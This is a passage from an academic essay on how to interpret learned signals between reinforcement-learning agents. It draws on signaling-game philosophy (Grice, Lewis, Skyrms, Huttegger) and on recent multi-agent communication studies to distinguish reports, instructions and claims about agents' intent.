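Suppose that in the larger building the partner walks over whenever it receives A. The team earns 10 if the target is there, loses 1 if it is not, and earns nothing if the partner stays where it is. Suppose also that the sender's errors come from a poor camera, so neither agent could do better by changing its habits. Without signals, walking over would lose 0.45 on average, so the partner should stay put and the baseline is 0. After an A, walking over earns 0.91 on average. All of the gain comes from the steps in which the target is visible, so the functional content of A is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "target visible", even though 83 percent of A signals are false alarms and only 17 percent are correct.

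A regression estimates one input to this calculation, the probability of each state given the signal. The researcher also needs the rewards and the receiver's responses, which a simulator can provide.

Other philosophers have different accounts of how a signal can be false. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, consider predatory fireflies that copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that approach. If the flash meant whatever it correlated with, it would mean "a willing mate or a hungry predator" and could never be false. They suggest taking the content from situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, also argues that the information a signal actually carries does not determine its content. As Skyrms and Barrett describe Birch's proposal, the content depends on the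 information the signal would carry in the nearest pattern of use that kept the states fully separate.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to meaning. Isaac (2018) defends a correlation-based account as an adequate theory of natural meaning, while Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, argues that the success of signaling models does not show that meaning is just a kind of information.

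"Natural meaning" is the philosopher Paul Grice's term for the sense in which smoke means fire and certain spots mean measles, whether or not anyone intends it. What a speaker means, by contrast, depends on intention. Roughly, the speaker intends to produce a belief or an action in a listener, and intends the listener to respond partly because the listener recognises this intention. Someone who secretly leaves another person's handkerchief at a crime scene wants the detective to form a belief, but does not mean anything by the handkerchief in this sense, because the trick works only if the detective does not recognise the intention.

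A coefficient is evidence of something like what Grice called natural meaning, but weaker. If spots mean measles in this sense, the patient has measles, but a symbol with a large odds ratio can occur without its target. Coefficients aren't evidence of speaker's meaning, which requires intentions. Skyrms argues that all meaning is natural, because evolution and learning are natural processes that create conventions, and that Grice's real distinction is between conventional and non-conventional meaning. If he is right, learned symbols can have meanings without intentions behind them. His argument supports saying that a reply weight has a meaning, but not that an agent has a wish.

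### Reports and instructions

Lewis distinguished a signal *that* something is so from a signal *to* do something, according to who has to work out the right response. A signal is indicative if the sender just passes on what it sees and the receiver deliberates. It is imperative if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts on the signal without deliberating. It is neutral if the agents' behaviour fits both descriptions.

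Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, argues that reports and instructions are indistinguishable in the simplest signaling games. Each signal goes with one state and the one act that suits that state, so it refers to both. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such meanings as hybrids of assertions and directives. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls signs that both describe and instruct "pushmi-pullyu" signs, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

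The alarm calls of California ground squirrels may depend on how urgent the threat is, rather than on the type of predator. The squirrels usually give one call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground. But Huttegger cites observations that they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. Urgency could also explain the usual pattern, because predators in the air usually arrive fast and those on the ground usually approach slowly. Huttegger suggests reading the urgent call as an instruction to flee and the other as a report that leaves the listener time to decide. A regression on typical encounters would have found a strong link with the type of predator, and only the unusual encounters could have revealed that urgency might explain the calls better.

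Huttegger modeled the distinction between indicative and imperative signals by adding to the signaling game a choice of whether to deliberate. In one state the sender has to deliberate and the receiver has to act at once, and in the other state the roles are reversed. Simulated populations always settled on a code with one signal of each kind.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reports two objections to Huttegger's account. The first is that linguists do not identify imperatives by checking who deliberated. The second, from Zollman, is that each of Huttegger's signals still carries perfect information about both the state and the act. Zollman proposed that an indicative signal should fix only the state, and an imperative signal only the act. In Zollman's game, two receivers have to do different things. The sender can either tell both of them the state and let each respond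 in its own way, or send each one a separate instruction.

A regression can help apply Zollman's test by showing how well the same symbol predicts the state and the receiver's act. Chen's own model suggests another regression. Part of each message in that model marks whether the rest is enough to determine the best act or whether the receiver also has to consult something that only it can see. A researcher could predict the receiver's act from the message, the receiver's own observation and their product. A message works more like an instruction if the observation makes no difference after it, and more like a report if the response depends on what the receiver sees. The pickup model in the furniture-lifting study could not show this, because its only inputs are message weights.

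### "I see it", "I am about to lift" and "lift now"

Suppose an agent sends symbol A exactly when it sees the target, and always lifts in the same step. Its partner lifts too. A log of 1,000 steps might contain only two kinds of step:

| Number of steps | Agent sees the target | Agent sends A | Agent lifts | Partner lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 900 | no | no | no | no |

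The symbol predicts all three facts perfectly. It could mean "I see it", "I am about to lift" or "lift now", and no regression on these data can determine which. If a model predicts A from seeing and lifting together, its two inputs are identical, so any split of the total weight between them fits equally well, however many more steps of the same kind are collected.

Unusual cases can separate the three meanings. The table shows when an agent would send A if it followed each of them sensibly:

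| Case | "I see it" | "I am about to lift" | "Lift now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the target but can't lift it | A | no A | no A |
| Partner is absent, but the agent lifts anyway | A | A | no A |
| Partner already knows about the target and is lifting | A | A | no A |

These tests work only if the agent can perceive the difference. If an invisible obstacle blocks the lift, the agent may still try, and sending A would still fit "I am about to lift". The agent also needs some experience of such cases in training, since it may otherwise keep sending A out of habit. An instruction is still an instruction when nobody is there to follow it, so an agent that keeps sending A when its partner is absent does not refute "lift now", and the test is much more informative if the agent stops.

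Once the data include steps in which the agent sees the target but can't lift it, an ordinary logistic regression can help show whether message A is tied more closely to seeing or to lifting. Suppose the agent sends A in 98 percent of the steps in which it sees the target and lifts it, 95 percent of those in which it sees the target but can't lift it, and 2 percent of those in which it doesn't see the target. A model that predicts A then has a coefficient of 6.84 for seeing and 0.95 for lifting. If the agent instead sends A in only 5 percent of the steps in which it sees the target but can't lift it, the two coefficients swap. The original log was limited by the lack of variety in its data rather than by the statistical method.

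Finding out what A means to the receiver requires a separate test. Suppose the researcher trains the partner for two jobs, lifting the target and clearing a path to it. When a partner assigned to clear a path receives A, it should start clearing if it treats A as "target in view" but try to lift if it treats A as "lift now". The furniture-lifting agents had only one job, and the expert program they imitated lifted whenever both agents were in position, so they had little need to distinguish these meanings during training.

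### Four claims about intent

People who describe learned signals often run together four claims:

1. The symbol predicts the agent's action.
2. The agent has a plan, and the symbol expresses it.
3. The agent sends the symbol in order to affect its partner.
4. The agent wants its partner to believe something.

A regression on new episodes can show that a symbol predicts an action, but a symbol can do this without causing the action. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, describe a simple organism in which a sender always switches two channels on or off together, but only one of them reaches the part that acts. Each channel carries one bit of information about the act, and once an observer knows the state of one, the other adds nothing. These measures therefore can't show which channel causes the act.

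The claim about a plan needs evidence that the agent's internal state already favours a course of action before the agent carries it out. A researcher could look for situations where the agent's current view is the same but its actions over the next few steps differ, and check whether the symbol predicts the difference. An even better test would be to alter the agent's internal state and see whether the symbol and the later actions change together. The pickup model can't support this claim, because it predicts an action in the same step as the message.

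The phrase "in order to affect its partner" can describe either the training or the agent. Training may have produced the symbol because of its effect on the partner, much as evolution produced alarm calls. To test this, researchers can remove the effect during training and see whether the agents still develop the symbol. When Lowe and colleagues scrambled all the messages during training, the link between symbols and actions remained, so the effect on the partner could not have produced that link.

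The sender may adjust its signals according to how its partner responds. It might stop sending when the partner is absent or already lifting, or send again when the partner fails to respond. To find out, the researcher has to change the partner's situation and see whether the sender's signals change. Measures of causal influence are not enough, because they cover only the signals' effect on the receiver.

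The claim about belief is the hardest to support, because the researcher has to separate what the partner knows from what it is about to do. Suppose the television moves while the partner is looking away. The partner's next action may be the same whether or not it noticed the move, but an agent that wants to inform its partner should signal more often when the partner didn't notice. A rule such as "signal when the partner faces away" would produce the same result, so the experiment should include many situations that have only the partner's ignorance in common. Even an agent that passed all these tests might not mean anything in Grice's sense, since it would also have to intend its partner to recognise what it was trying to do.

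### Messages made from imagined steps

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, built agents whose messages are supposed to express plans by design. Two agents on a grid have to reach two different goals within 200 steps, and each can see only the squares near it. In the "intention communication" version, an agent composes its message as follows:

1. The network combines the agent's recent observations and its partner's last message into a summary of 64 numbers.
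2. It samples an imaginary action from the agent's own policy and predicts what the next summary would be. It does this for three steps.
3. Another part of the network condenses the three predicted summaries into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values.

Hill and colleagues compared this with agents that learned to send a single bit without any imagined steps, and with agents that could not communicate. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes:

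| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Message from imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 99.9 |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 96.5 |

The differences are very large, but the paper gives no error bars, and the comparison changes both the size of the message and how it is produced. Eight symbols with eight values can carry 24 bits, while the learned message carries one bit. Hill and colleagues also tried larger learned messages, but these agents reached a 1 percent success rate only when they sent a single symbol with two or three values. A better comparison would compute the eight-symbol message from the agent's present summary instead of the imagined ones, which would show how much the imagined steps contribute.

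The message also probably does not express a plan in the ordinary sense. The agent chooses its real action directly from the first summary, at the same time as it generates the imagined steps, so those steps do not guide that action. The first imagined action is a separate random draw from the same policy and may differ from the real one. The training that Hill and colleagues describe rewards success at the task but does not check the predicted summaries against what happens. So although the design determines how the network computes the message, it does not guarantee that the message is an accurate forecast. Researchers could test this with a regression that predicts the agent's next three actions, first from its observations alone and then with the message added.

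The learned bit is another example of a message that predicts an agent's actions without having much effect. Hill and colleagues tested the agents on a 6 × 6 grid where both could see everything. One agent moved up in 13.5 percent of steps after receiving a 0 and 4.5 percent after receiving a 1, an odds ratio of 3.3. Yet when the researchers replaced every message with a 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4 to 88.6 percent. With 1,000 test episodes in each condition, a difference this small could easily be chance. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively use the messages, but the bit and the receiver's movements may instead have both depended on the positions that both agents could see.

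### Coordination without a shared code

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that two agents that coordinate perfectly through signals may use the same signals in opposite ways, so perfect coordination doesn't prove that they understand each other.

Their agents play a signaling game from separate rooms. The sender sees one of two states, red or green, and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and either opens or closes a switch. Both agents earn 1 if the action suits the state and lose 1 if it does not. The sender never sees the action, and neither agent knows in advance which action suits which state. The agents take turns in the two roles. Each keeps one record of how well a signal has worked for each state when sending, and another of how well each action has worked in response to the signal when receiving.

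Suppose that opening the switch is right for red and closing it is right for green. A pair can then settle on these habits:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | After signal a | After signal b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b | closes | opens |
| Agent 2 | b | a | opens | closes |

Every exchange succeeds. When agent 1 sees red, it sends a, and agent 2 correctly opens the switch. When agent 2 sees red, it sends b, and agent 1 correctly opens the switch. But if agent 1 received a, its own signal for red, it would close the switch.

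Kondylidis and colleagues measured how often the receiver met the "sender's intent" by taking the same action the sender would have taken in response to the signal. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. Each run had 10,000 episodes, followed by a change in who interacted with whom and another 10,000 episodes.

| Agents at first | Reward | Intent met | Change | Final reward | Final intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
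| Two | 1.00 | 0.49 | a third agent joins | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Three, in all pairings | 0.99 | 0.98 | a fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three, two of which never interact | 0.99 | 0.50 | those two begin to interact | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Pairs earned the maximum reward, but intent was met only about half the time. The paper puts 40 percent of pairs near 0 and 40 percent near 1. The standard deviation of 0.49 implies that almost every pair was at one extreme or the other, so the true split was probably closer to half and half. An even split would be expected if the code from agent 1 to agent 2 developed independently of the code from agent 2 to agent 1, since two codes chosen at random from two possibilities match half the time.

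When three agents all interact, none of them can keep using one code for sending and the opposite code for receiving. Agent 3 receives signals from both agent 1 and agent 2, and it can respond correctly to both only if they use the same code. The same is true of the other two receivers, so all three agents have to send the same signals for the same states. If two of the agents have never interacted, each agent can still use opposite codes for sending and receiving, and the conflict appears only when those two meet.

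Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a group needs at least three agents, all of which interact, to be sure of developing shared interpretations. This holds for agents that learn separately in their setting, but sharing parameters would probably produce them too. The furniture-lifting agents used almost the same network, so they were unlikely to develop opposite codes. The foraging agents of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, which learned separately in pairs, usually failed when they had to work with copies of themselves.

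In the mismatched pair above, each agent's signals predict the state perfectly. But if both agents send equally often and the researcher pools their messages in one regression, signal a goes with red half the time and green half the time, so its coefficient is zero. A large coefficient for one agent also does not show that its partner would use the signal the same way.

The word "intent" in the paper needs some care, because the agents have records of past rewards, and nothing in the design represents what a sender wants the receiver to do or believe. The measure compares an agent's habits as a sender with its habits as a receiver. The mismatched pairs are good evidence that two agents can coordinate successfully without one having a correct idea of how the other interprets its signals.

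### Intentional language as shorthand

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using words such as "want" and "believe" for systems whose inner workings may be simple. An observer who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when facing a computer, because predicting a sensible move is much easier than tracing the program. On this view, Jain and colleagues' talk of a "wish" is justified if it helps predict what the agents do.

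One objection to taking the intentional stance toward the furniture-moving agents is that they are not very rational. They often choose incompatible actions, so predictions that assume good sense will often be wrong. A defender can reply that people also make mistakes, and that the stance only needs to predict better than the alternatives. But Jain and colleagues used the word "wishes" to describe a coefficient they had already found. Saying that "agent 2 wishes agent 1 to pass" adds nothing to the statement that agent 1 passes more often after a large reply weight, unless it also predicts something new, such as what agent 2 does when agent 1 fails to pass.

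Biologists use a more cautious shorthand when they say that an alarm call has functional reference to a predator. They mean that callers give it mainly for that predator and listeners respond appropriately, without claiming to know what the caller has in mind. Shea and colleagues give the example of the vervet monkey's snake call, which can mean "snake" even if many calls are false alarms, because the listeners' response is useful when there is a snake. They acknowledge that talk of content in such simple systems might seem metaphorical, but reply that functional content gives "content" a precise definition and makes it possible to say when a signal is false.

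Biologists also speak of deception in this way. Skyrms and Barrett discuss an experiment in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms near wild capuchin monkeys. Some monkeys gave urgent alarm calls when there was no predator, and nearly all of them were subordinates trying to take food from a more dominant monkey. The calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40 percent of the time. "False alarm" and "deception" are both useful descriptions, if "deception" means a false signal that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Neither term requires the caller to want the other monkey to believe that a predator is near. The caller may have learned only that calling in this situation often leads to food.

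The case against intentional language is that readers will take it literally. "Wishes" suggests that agent 2 represents what its partner might do, prefers one possibility and sends the weight to bring it about. Nothing in the regression supports this, and Huttegger's models show that signals can work as reports or instructions between agents that have no beliefs or desires.

But banning all such language would go too far. A purely statistical description cannot distinguish a false alarm from a correct one, and Skyrms notes that signaling games are compatible with mental states but do not require them. It is better to choose words that match the evidence. If altering the reply weight makes agent 1 pass, and passing at those moments helps the pair, it is reasonable to say that a large weight works as a request. Calling it a "wish" would be justified only if agent 2 also adjusted its signals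 to the result, for example by sending another large weight when agent 1 had not passed and stopping when agent 1 was unable to respond.
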